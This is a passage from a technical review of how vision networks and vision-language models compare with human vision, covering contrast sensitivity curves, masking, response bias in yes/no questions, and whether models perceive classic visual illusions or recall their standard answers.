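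| 7. Response by frequency | Correct order | Yellow-blue exceeds black and white | Correct order for colour, but colour exceeds black and white |
| 8. Stronger background | Lowers the response | Raises it at 3 cpd, hardly changes it at 12 | Lowers it at 3 cpd, raises it at 12 |
| 9. Background of similar frequency | Largest loss close to the matching frequency | Raises the response at 12 cpd | Some backgrounds raise the response |
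| 10. Parallel background | Largest loss | Largest loss for nearly perpendicular backgrounds | Largest loss for nearly perpendicular backgrounds |

Bio-UNet's clearest failure is in its black-and-white contrast sensitivity, and segmentation accuracy would not reveal it. With the contrast fixed at 5%, the model's response keeps growing as the pattern gets finer, even where human sensitivity falls steeply. The segmentation task may have caused this, because fine detail helps a network place the outline of a car to the exact pixel.

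PerceptNet gets masking backwards. Its response to a 3 cycles-per-degree pattern grows when a background of the same frequency is added, and grows further as the background gets stronger. A person would find the pattern harder to see against that background. The network has this flaw even though it was trained on ratings of distorted photographs, in which busy areas hide some of the distortion.

The shape of PerceptNet's curve on a blank background suggests why. In the simplest case, the pattern and the background line up and their contrasts add. If the response grows as the square of contrast, a pattern of contrast c on a background of contrast m adds (c + m)² − m² to the response. A pattern of 0.1 then adds 0.01 on a blank field and 0.05 on a background of 0.2, so an accelerating curve produces reversed masking. If the response instead grows as the square root of contrast, the same background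 cuts the added response to about a third, so a curve that levels off produces masking like that in humans.

Bio-UNet fits this account when the background has the same frequency as the pattern. At 3 cpd its response levels off and such backgrounds lower it, while at 12 cpd its response accelerates and they raise it. The account doesn't explain why a background of a different frequency can also raise the response at 3 cpd. That error must come from how filters for different frequencies affect one another.

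### Where the scores and the curves disagree

The average scores, with their spreads, are 0.68 ± 0.14 for BioMultiLayer, 0.26 ± 0.26 for PerceptNet and 0.20 ± 0.34 for Bio-UNet. Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared the models' scores with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. BioMultiLayer differs from PerceptNet with p = 0.008 and from Bio-UNet with p = 0.007. Between PerceptNet and Bio-UNet, p is 0.26.

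The p-values are probably too small, because the test assumes independent scores and the masking properties share some scores. The p-values also apply only to these three networks, and do not show that models built from vision science outperform trained ones in general.

Individual scores mostly agree with the curves, but PerceptNet's red-green response is an exception. Its curves shift with the background colour in the same directions as people's, so they are in the right order and the rank correlation is high. But its curves are nearly straight, while people's are S-shaped, so PerceptNet responds about as strongly to a step between two strong reds as to an equal step from grey to pale red.

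Adding a Pearson correlation would hardly help, since it barely separates a straight line from a curve that levels off. A better check is to divide the change in response over the first step away from grey by the change over the last step. The human curve is roughly x/(10 + |x|), where x is the distance from grey on the test's scale of −20 to 20. With steps of 5 units, the ratio is 5 for this curve and 1 for a straight line. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* acknowledges that its correlations miss such changes of slope and leaves a better measure to later work.

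Responses can also fall in the correct order by chance. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) tested networks that turn noise into images on five strengths of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. In one layer, at one stage of noise removal, the response rose in perfect order with the strength of the illusion. Random responses would do so once in 120 tries, so a search over many layers and stages can find a perfect order by chance. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because it used the layer that suited the trained network best.

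A model can rank conditions in the same order as people do even when its response curve peaks in the wrong place. Saini and colleagues also tested their DINOv2-based distance measure with gratings added to 16 photographs. As in people, its sensitivity was lower in busy areas, and lower for fine oblique gratings than for horizontal and vertical ones. But its sensitivity to black-and-white gratings peaked at a lower spatial frequency than human sensitivity does. This mismatch deserves less weight than PerceptNet's straight lines, because the position of the peak depends on the assumed number of pixels per degree.

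### From a faulty curve to a parameter

BioMultiLayer has the opposite fault to PerceptNet. In its first layer, the response to colour on a grey background is too sharp, rising steeply near grey and then hardly at all. In a model made of normalisation stages, the response of a single colour channel on a grey background is Kx/(b + |x|), where the constant b controls the sharpness, K sets the height, and the sign of x makes the responses to red and green opposite. The table shows how the response between grey and 20 units is distributed for three made-up values of b.

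| b | Share of the rise in the first 5 units | Share of the rise in the last 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 29% | 22% |
| Straight line | 25% | 25% |

Vila-Tomás and colleagues tried a smaller and a larger b, showing the model the same colours each time. The smaller b made the curves even sharper and lowered their correlation with the human curves. The larger b smoothed them and gave the highest correlation of the three versions.

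Whether to raise or lower b depends on the fault. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues had lowered b in the last stage because backgrounds of fine stripes had too little effect there. Raising b smooths the curve but also weakens adaptation to the background, so fixing one fault can worsen the other.

BioMultiLayer's first-layer curves on coloured backgrounds were already very smooth, and raising b for every background would smooth them further. In the 2025 version of the paper, Vila-Tomás and colleagues suggested an illumination-dependent term in the denominator, which could soften the curve on grey alone. The published repair covers only the colour curves, so it remains unclear how the new b affects the other properties.

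### How much weight the method can bear

The highest-scoring model is the authors' own, and its design includes some of the properties being tested. Its first layer has human-like colour channels by design, so it passes the spectral test there automatically. Its later filters have the shapes required by the receptive-field test. Its designers had also tuned the last stage to facts about masking, and three of the ten tested properties involve masking.

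Vila-Tomás and colleagues concede that the results on spectral sensitivity and receptive fields are unsurprising, but argue that nobody built in the contrast sensitivity functions, which have the right shapes and relative heights. This is only partly convincing, because the design probably explains much of the shape of the black-and-white curve. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* describes the third stage as filtering by centre-surround receptive fields or by the contrast sensitivity function, and Martinez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this filter explains the model's weak response to fine detail. A better defence is that the test found faults in the testers' own model, including the sharp colour curves and masking that peaks at slightly the wrong frequency.

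The human curves for brightness, colour adaptation and masking come partly from looking at the stimuli. Vila-Tomás and colleagues say this is no substitute for careful measurement, but the effects are strong enough to show when a model gets them wrong. In the 2025 version, which had no numerical scores, they wrote that the test's partly qualitative nature "is not a problem in practice", because it ranked the three networks according to their origins. That argument is somewhat circular, because it counts the ranking as a success for matching their expectation that a model built from vision science would come first.

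Judgements made by looking at the curves can also change. In 2025, both of PerceptNet's colour channels were judged to be opponent, and Bio-UNet's showed opponent-like swings at the wrong height. In the 2026 article, one of PerceptNet's channels barely responds and Bio-UNet's are clearly non-human. New measurements may explain some of the change. The ranking of the three networks stayed the same.

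Measured curves would remove much of the doubt. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) compares networks with human curves from the RAID dataset, which covers geometric changes to images such as shifts. The curves come from maximum likelihood difference scaling, in which observers judge which of two pairs of images differs more and a program finds the scale that makes their judgements most likely. The same method could give a measured curve for each background in the masking grid.

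The remaining limit is that all three networks are small, and none is an encoder in wide use. Plotting curves is no harder for a large model, as Cai and colleagues showed with their plots for one encoder from each family. Repairing a large model is harder, and even a small network is hard to repair if its parameters have no known meaning. *Parametric PerceptNet* (2024) compared versions of PerceptNet whose filters follow formulas from vision science with a version whose filters are free. In the free version, the filters have no particular physical meaning, and normalisation strengthens patterns without regard to their local contrast. A wrong curve from such a network does not identify any one constant as the cause.

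Vila-Tomás and colleagues agree that repairs to complex models may not be so simple. They suggest adding a penalty during training for a wrong frequency curve, or changing the training images, for example by including fog, which lowers contrast. A segmentation network with normalisation strengthened weak contrasts in foggy scenes even though its training images contained no fog. Ordinary segmentation networks did this less, and only after training on foggy images. Bio-UNet was trained only on images of clear days, which may be one reason its masking curves are wrong.

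## What happens when a model is asked in words whether it sees a pattern?

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (*Neural Networks*, 2026) measured the contrast sensitivity of eight open vision-language models from their "yes" and "no" answers. Some of the curves resemble the human contrast sensitivity function in shape and some come closer to it in height, but none does both. The curves also change with the wording of the question.

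### From "yes" answers to a threshold

Each stimulus was a patch of filtered noise four degrees wide, with a mean luminance of 40 cd/m². Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.8, at each spatial frequency. They asked each model questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" in 25 wordings, with ten noise images per contrast for each wording, for a total of 40,000 questions per model at each frequency.

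Suppose a model answers "yes" to 2 of the 10 images at 2% contrast and to 8 of the 10 at 6%. The Weibull function can be rearranged into a straight line:

ln[−ln(1 − P)] = β ln c − β ln α.

The left side is −1.50 for P = 0.2 and 0.48 for P = 0.8. The slope β is the difference between these values divided by ln 6 − ln 2, which is 1.98/1.10 = 1.80. Putting either point back into the equation gives an α of 4.6%. The model reaches 50% "yes" at a contrast of α(ln 2)^(1/β) = 3.76%, so its sensitivity is 1/0.0376, or about 27. A real fit works the same way but uses all 160 contrasts.

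### Eight models against the human curve

The human reference curve comes from the Standard Spatial Observer and peaks at 4 to 6 cpd. The table compares each model's curve, averaged over the wordings, with this reference.

| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
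| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The two models whose curves best match the shape of the human curve have the largest errors. The errors are in units of sensitivity, and four of them lie between 130.6 and 131.6, although those models' correlations range from 0.31 to 0.86. This would happen if all four models had very low sensitivity. A model with no sensitivity would have an error equal to the root mean square of the human curve, which is probably close to 131 or 132. The curve for Qwen2.5-VL 3B would then be shaped like the human curve, with a peak in roughly the right place but a fraction of the height.

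LLaVA-1.5 has the smallest error, so its sensitivity is probably closest to human levels overall, unless it simply says "yes" more readily.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues extended the method to CLIP and SigLIP 2, which cannot answer questions. They compared each image with two captions, such as "a flat image" and "an image with a pattern", and took the closer caption as the answer. Both models had flatter and higher curves than the eight that answer in words. This comparison has its own bias, since one caption may be closer to noise images whatever their contrast.

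### The same image, another wording

Ten of the 25 wordings replace "pattern" with another noun, ten use adjectives such as "noticeable" and "discernible", and five change the word order. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used two measures of how much the answers depended on the wording. Entropy is 0 when all wordings get the same answer and highest when the answers split evenly. Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If 20 wordings get a "yes" and 5 get a "no", the entropy is 0.72 bits and the consistency is 0.67.

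The InternVL2.5 models had high entropy and low consistency, meaning that small changes in wording often changed their answers. LLaVA-1.5 was more stable, but stability is only useful if the answers also depend on the image, because a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent.

Part of the variation comes from the nouns in the questions, which include "motif", "design", "composition" and "noise". A person who clearly sees a patch of random texture could reasonably say that it contains noise but no motif. The five changes of word order test stability better because they keep the meaning nearly constant.

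The average over wordings also depends most on the ones that get "yes" answers most easily. If 24 wordings each give a sensitivity of 10 and one gives 199, the average is 17.6, nearly twice the median of 10.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, found that models report smaller distortions when the question is more specific. They showed models an original photograph and a distorted copy, and increased the distortion until the model reported a difference. When the question named the type of distortion, the average threshold of four models fell by 38% for blur and by 68% for banding, the visible steps that can appear in smooth gradients. People may also do better when told what to look for, so this effect is not necessarily a fault.

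### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

The Weibull function used for the fits is zero at zero contrast, so fitting it means assuming that a model never answers "yes" to a blank image. Suppose the model from the worked example also answers "yes" to 30% of the images in which it detects nothing. Its "yes" rate at contrast c is then 0.3 + 0.7 P(c), where P(c) is the probability that it detects the pattern. This rate reaches 50% when P is 0.286, which lowers the threshold from a contrast of 3.76% to 2.5%. The measured sensitivity rises from 27 to 40, although the model detects patterns no better. If the model answered "yes" to more than half of blank images, it would have no 50% threshold, because its "yes" rate would be above 50% at every contrast.

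The ten images at zero contrast, one of the 160 contrasts, give little information about false alarms. Noise multiplied by zero is uniform grey, so the images are identical, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will answer all ten the same way. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues do not report these answers.

With a proper set of blank images, a tester can separate a model's sensitivity (d′) from its criterion for saying "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formula,

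c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where c now stands for the criterion instead of contrast. A positive value means a reluctance to say "yes". The next table compares two invented wordings, each tested on 100 patterns of the same contrast and 100 blanks.

| Wording | "Yes" to patterns | "Yes" to blanks | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

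The model detects the pattern almost equally well under both wordings, but by the 50% rule this contrast is above threshold for wording A and below it for wording B.

Shifts of this size have occurred in language models judging texts. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16. Those tests contained no images, but if vision-language models behave the same way, much of the variation between wordings in the contrast experiment may come from shifts in the criterion.

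Several studies of images have found strong biases. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares how well models and people tell real photographs of faces from generated ones. The criterion, which is negative when answers are biased towards "generated" and positive when they are biased towards "real", was close to zero for people from their 20s to their 60s. Among models, it ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 96.2% of the generated portraits but only 31.8% of the real ones. The newest models were better than young adults at telling the two apart but were still biased. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as generated.

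In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) compared models with 1,250 people on finding a target among other objects. The error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82, so similar displays were hard for both. But when the target was absent from a complex display, people searched for longer and usually answered correctly, while models tended to give the same answer, "present" or "absent", whatever the display.

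A model's "yes" can conflict with the rest of its answer. In one example from *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), researchers asked a model whether an image showed a normal scene. It answered "yes", but its explanation called the scene unconventional. When the researchers reduced the model's attention to its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, the answer changed to "no" and the explanation still called the scene unconventional.

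Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one of the eight models in the contrast study, favours answering "yes". In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found this bias so strong on questions about simple scenes that they analysed only the questions whose correct answer was "yes".

Such results are hard to interpret without blanks, as the 3B version of the same model shows. In a pilot test by Chen and colleagues, it reported a contrast difference in 75% of pairs at distortion levels up to 5, where people do not yet notice one. Chen and colleagues describe this as extremely high sensitivity, but their procedure contains no pairs of identical images, so a tendency to answer "yes" would explain the result equally well. In their main experiment, which checked answers more strictly, the same model needed an average contrast distortion of level 36 to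 detect a difference, compared with 3.4 for twelve people.

The gap between people and models in that experiment is uncertain, because people looked for flicker between the two images. Flicker makes small changes easier to see, and the models received the images as separate inputs.

### Steps too coarse for the human peak

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used contrasts 0.005 apart, so the lowest above zero is 0.5% and the next is 1%. A model that detected a pattern at 0.5% contrast half of the time would have a sensitivity of about 200, near the peak of the human curve. With a β of 3, it would answer "yes" to 99.6% of the images at 1%, so only one of the 160 contrasts would lie on the rising part of its curve, too few to determine both α and β. Thresholds of 0.2% and 0.3% would be indistinguishable.

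This matters little for models with thresholds of several percent, which probably include most of the eight. It would matter for a model as sensitive as people, which is the case the comparison is meant to detect. Spacing 159 contrasts in equal ratios from 0.1% to 80% would put neighbouring contrasts about 4% apart without extra computation. The weakest of these patterns would need floating-point input.

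### Asking which patch has more contrast

Kumaran and colleagues instead used forced choice, showing models two patches of 4 cpd noise side by side and asking which had the higher contrast. The contrasts averaged 0.28, and the difference between them varied across trials. The models answered with the letters M and V, which swapped sides on half of the trials so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

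Kumaran and colleagues used new noise in each trial, because repeating an identical image would add no information. The slope of a model's psychometric function therefore reflects how much its answers vary between different images of equal contrast, whereas a person's answers also vary when the image stays the same.

Each curve shows the share of "right" answers at each contrast difference, and the published results give its width or its slope. The just-noticeable difference is half the distance between the curve's 25% and 75% points. Dividing it by the starting value, 0.28, gives the Weber fraction, which is the smallest noticeable change as a share of that value.

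| Model | Just-noticeable difference | Weber fraction | Difference at which both sides are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.050 | 18% | +0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.044 | 16% | +0.019 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.019 | 7% | −0.043 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.009 | 3% | +0.014 |

The differences are the right patch's contrast minus the left's. The newer models discriminate contrast more finely, and Gemini Flash 3 does so about five times as finely as Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Kumaran and colleagues used only one average contrast and tested no people on these images, so the figures rank the models but do not show whether they follow Weber's law or match human discrimination. The patterns were also strong, so the results give little information about the faintest pattern a model can detect.

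The last column shows that bias remains in forced choice. Gemma 4 chose the right-hand patch half of the time even when its contrast was 0.043 lower, more than twice the model's just-noticeable difference. The bias was worse when the models compared the sizes of two circles, one above the other. Gemma 4 was correct on only 50.9% of trials, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to a large response bias. A tester who looked only at accuracy would mistake this for an inability to see differences in size. Fitting a curve to the answers separates bias, which shifts the curve, from sensitivity, which sets its slope, unless the model is so biased that its answers hardly vary.

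To measure a contrast sensitivity function in this way, the tester could make one of the two patches uniform grey and ask which one contains the texture. Each pair should appear in both orders, and the threshold would be the contrast that gives 75% correct answers. The tester should fit human data in the same way. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a study of how well people judge correlation in scatterplots, fitted Weibull functions to a trained image model's choices and refitted the original human answers in the same way, because the earlier human study had used a different threshold rule.

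With open models, a tester can also record the probabilities of the two answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers, called logits, grew steadily with the contrast difference. Among trials of similar difficulty, it also predicted which answers were correct. A graded measure like this gives more information per trial than a one-word answer, and averaging it over both orders removes a fixed preference for one side.

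### Do the curves predict errors on photographs?

If a model depends most on the spatial frequencies it detects best, disturbing those frequencies should reduce its accuracy most. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten easy classes. They either weakened one band of frequencies in each photograph or added noise in that band, keeping the total pixel error the same for every band. Accuracy fell most near the peak of the model's sensitivity curve, and adding noise reduced it more than weakening the band did. The researchers call the noisy images adversarial, although the noise is random and not designed to fool a particular model.

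The results cover two models, InternVL3 2B and 8B, whose sensitivity curves both peak at medium frequencies. The more sensitive model also lost more accuracy. This supports a link between the curves and the errors, but object recognition may depend on medium frequencies in any model, whatever its answers about noise patches. Testing a model whose curve is flat or peaks elsewhere would separate the two explanations. If its accuracy still fell most at medium frequencies, the sensitivity curve would not predict the loss.

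### Judging the contrast of photographs

Verbal answers can also be compared with human judgements of clearly visible differences. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used ten scenes, each rendered by seven methods that compress a wide range of luminance to fit a screen. Twenty people had compared the renderings in pairs for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. Six models made the same comparisons three times each, giving 3,780 assessments.

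Mehmood and colleagues turned the choices into scales with Thurstone's law of comparative judgement. If 84% of observers choose rendering A over rendering B, the corresponding z-score is about 1, so A is placed about one unit above B. They then correlated each model's ranking of the seven methods with the human ranking. The last column below shows how often a model's answers about contrast changed between runs.

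| Model | Contrast | Colourfulness | Changed answers on contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.11 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 6.7% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.14 | 0.89 | 17.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever changed its answers about contrast, yet its ranking agreed only moderately with people's. Repeating a question therefore measures how stable a model's answers are, but it cannot replace comparing them with people's.

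With only seven items to rank, small differences between correlations mean little, since two swaps of neighbouring items can lower a perfect score to 0.93. GPT-5.2 agreed best with people on overall preference, at 0.86, while the other five models scored between 0.54 and 0.64. However, it gave contrast more weight than people did, and people's preferences depended more on colourfulness.

Mehmood and colleagues labelled the first image in each pair A and the second B, and do not report reversing the order, which is a possible weakness. Three runs in the same order would repeat any preference for the first image, so a biased model would look consistent. InternVL3.5's answers differed from those of the other five models on 41% to 52% of contrast comparisons, compared with the half expected from two models answering at random. Testing it on reversed pairs would show whether its answers depended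 on image order.

Several models matched people's judgments of contrast more closely in scenes where people saw clearer differences between the renderings. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that such models can help screen images quickly but cannot yet replace experiments with people.

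## Do models that report visual illusions respond to the image or to its fame?

The best-known visual illusions appear in many textbooks and web pages, usually beside an explanation of what people see. A vision-language model that gives the usual answer may have got it from the image or from the explanation. This ambiguity does not arise when a model reports a pattern in a patch of random noise, because its training data cannot have included a description of that patch.

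In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in short fins. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. Vision scientists call the fins inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion.

Illusions appeal to testers because people err in a known direction, even when they know the truth. Watanabe (2026) points out in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* that the lines still look unequal after one has measured them, so the effect is evidence about perception rather than judgement. A system that makes the same error may process images in a way similar to people's.

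Networks reproduced some illusions before they could answer in words. In 2018 Watanabe and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next frames of a video also predicted motion in still pictures that seem to rotate. In 2019 Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed that convolutional networks trained for tasks such as removing noise also reproduce brightness and colour illusions. These networks had not learned from text, so they could not have been repeating written explanations of the illusions.

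Vision-language models can answer many questions about illusions without seeing the images. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about illusions and odd scenes, and included a model with its vision switched off. That model correctly answered 87.95% of the questions about motion illusions and 61.11% of those about geometric and spatial illusions. People who saw the images averaged 93.30% over the whole set. For motion illusions, the wording of the questions and general knowledge were nearly enough to find the right answers.

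### Look-alikes that fool nobody

A simple way to test whether a model is repeating a remembered answer is to change the figure so that the answer becomes wrong. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) did this for ten illusions. Its look-alikes included Müller-Lyer figures whose lines really differed greatly in length, and an ordinary duck in place of the famous drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit.

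GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the three strongest of the eight models Ullman tested, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of them that way. They also described some of the plain control images as illusions. The test was small, with one look-alike per illusion, and Ullman scored the answers himself and did not test people.

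Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested 52 people as well as models and asked two separate questions about each figure. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, a circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal circle surrounded by large ones. Participants and models had to say which circle is bigger and which appears bigger.

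On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the images, compared with 62.5% for people, who often got the physical fact wrong. Shinozaki and colleagues then tested look-alikes of the illusions that GPT-4o had answered perfectly. People got both questions right for all of their look-alikes, but GPT-4o did so for only 14.3%. For another 81%, it correctly said which circle, line or shade appeared greater but got the physical fact wrong. Claude 3.5 got both questions right for none of its look-alikes. These percentages rest on about 20 images per model, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. GPT-4o's apparent advantage over people on genuine illusions came at least partly from knowing the standard answer.

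### Real differences inside famous figures

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a larger test called VI-Probe. It covers 27 illusions, 11 of size, 7 of colour and brightness and 9 of orientation. A program generates four main versions of each:

- The original illusion, in which the two targets are physically equal. In the orientation illusions the lines are straight, parallel or aligned.
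- An altered version with the inducers still present but a real difference between the targets, in ten strengths.
- A control for the original, with the same targets but no inducers.
- A control for each altered version, with the real difference but no inducers.

The question concerns the physical fact, for example "Are the two black lines of equal length?" Sun and colleagues also ask the opposite question, whether the lines differ, and count an image as correct only if both answers are right. A model that says "yes" to everything therefore scores zero. For 25 of the 27 illusions, a model that always judges the targets equal would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions. (The other two ask whether there is a boundary between neighbouring regions.)

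GPT-5 came close to that pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | Illusion multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
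| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.7 | 23.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

Averaging over original and altered versions would hide differences in how models respond. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48.1% on illusions, but GPT-5 almost always judges the targets equal and Haiku does not.

The control images matter because GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the real differences when no inducers were present. Some of its failure on altered illusions is therefore ordinary difficulty in seeing the difference, or a readiness to call two things equal. To separate this from the effect of the illusion, Sun and colleagues calculate the illusion multiplier,

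R = |A(original illusion) − A(altered illusion)| / |A(original control) − A(altered control)|,

where A is accuracy. (They add 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For GPT-5 the loss is 87.3 points with inducers and 44.3 without, so R is 1.97.

Sun and colleagues interpret a multiplier above 1 as memory overriding vision, one near 1 as competition between the two, and one below 1 as weak vision. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fall in the first group, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in the second, and all the Qwen models in the third. The smallest OpenAI and Anthropic models had low multipliers, and the flagships had higher ones. The two Gemini models followed the same pattern. From these results, Sun and colleagues concluded that reliance on memory grows with capability.

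The multiplier is only a rough guide because very different behaviour can produce similar values. It is low for Claude Haiku 4.5 because that model does about equally well on original and altered illusions, but it is also low for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which misses almost every real difference with or without inducers. A value near 1 means only that the two losses are about equal, which is weak evidence for a competition inside the model. A plainer measure is how much accuracy a model loses on real differences when inducers are present. The loss is 47.8 points for GPT-5, 29.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 21.6 for Claude Opus 4.1, 10.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.2 for Qwen3-VL 235B. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scores 3.3 points higher with inducers.

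Even a large loss of accuracy does not prove recall. A model subject to the illusion as people are could report that the targets are equal because the inducers cancel a real difference in the opposite direction. But the inducers can cancel a difference only up to the size of the illusion, so such a model should detect larger ones. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5% at every strength of alteration, including strengths that people noticed about 95% of the time. It also judged the original targets equal, which a model subject to the illusion would not do. Recall therefore explains GPT-5's results better than susceptibility to the illusion does.

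The curves for the controls are harder to trust. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see. They describe the gap between GPT-5's control and illusion curves as constant at about 62 points, but by their own figures it shrinks from roughly 67 points to 22. The strength scale may not measure what it appears to, so the flat illusion curve is safer evidence than any comparison between strengths.

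### Figures with the targets missing

In a further test, Sun and colleagues showed the inducers of the Müller-Lyer figure (the fins) without the target lines, and asked whether the two lines were equal. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three of the seven Qwen models gave the standard answer, "equal", every time.

This may not be pure recall, because the fins still mark out two equal gaps that a model could sensibly compare. The Ebbinghaus version is a stronger test of recall, because removing the central circles leaves nothing suitable to compare. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini still called the absent circles equal every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 18% of cases, and the Claude and Qwen models never did. Reliance on memory therefore varies with the figure as well as the model.

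Sun and colleagues also told the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge only from what was visible. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 66.0% on altered versions but fell from 98.3% to 14.1% on originals. The average of the two fell from 50% to 40%.

They describe this as a switch from recall to visual analysis. The controls complicate that account, because GPT-5 still judged equal targets equal in every original control and called them different only when the inducers were present, which is the illusion people report. It may have taken the instruction as a request to say how the figure looked, and the standard answer to that is "different". The result still doesn't show whether GPT-5 saw a difference or remembered that people see one.

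### What the 2026 challenge added

The DataCV Workshop (2026) held a competition on this problem. Entrants had to answer yes/no questions about classic illusions, some of them altered, using a model that they could prompt but not train. The leaderboard in *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the winner's score as 71.67%, where chance is 50%. The winner scored 81.43% on original images and 61.90% on altered ones. Another team scored 83.33% on originals but only 34.76% on altered images. Guo and colleagues came second with a long prompt that forbade estimates of length or angle and asked the model to question its first answer. They scored 70.48% on originals and 67.62% on altered images, but did not test which part of the prompt helped.

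The winning entry, described in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026), let a Gemini model draw reference lines on the image and crop parts of it. Without these tools, models were nearly perfect on genuine illusions and well below chance on altered ones. Wang and Wang suspect that this pattern comes from the training data, because almost every illusion picture on the internet is genuine. They did not test this by training a model on altered pictures.

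In Wang and Wang's logs, the model checked whether a line was straight by drawing a straight reference line at the right height and cropping the region around both. The cropped image showed the target line curving away from the reference, but the model often still reported that it was straight. This suggests that the error often arises when the model goes from the visual evidence to an answer, although they do not count how often this failure occurred.

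Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, report a much higher score, 90.48% with Claude Opus 4.6, and second place. This conflicts with the leaderboard in Guo and colleagues, where that score would have come first by a wide margin. Zha and colleagues altered the pictures to remove the inducers, for instance by cutting out two coloured strips and placing them side by side on grey, and then took a majority vote of five answers. Some of their prompts also told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic, which raises its threshold for reporting a difference. The score therefore measures the whole procedure and is weak evidence of how Claude Opus 4.6 perceives an illusion.

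### New drawings and eight instructions

Another approach is to avoid famous pictures. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs of illusions in everyday scenes. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, answered 61.39% and 59.22% of the questions about them correctly. But the researchers found the photographs by searching the web for real-world optical illusions, so models may have trained on the same pictures with their captions.

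Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classic illusions, varying their colours, sizes and positions. Each illusion has a normal version, a version with the inducers reversed, and a control without them. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, the fins swap places, so the other line should look longer, although the two lines are equal in both versions.

Every image came with one of eight kinds of instruction, which for the Müller-Lyer figure were:

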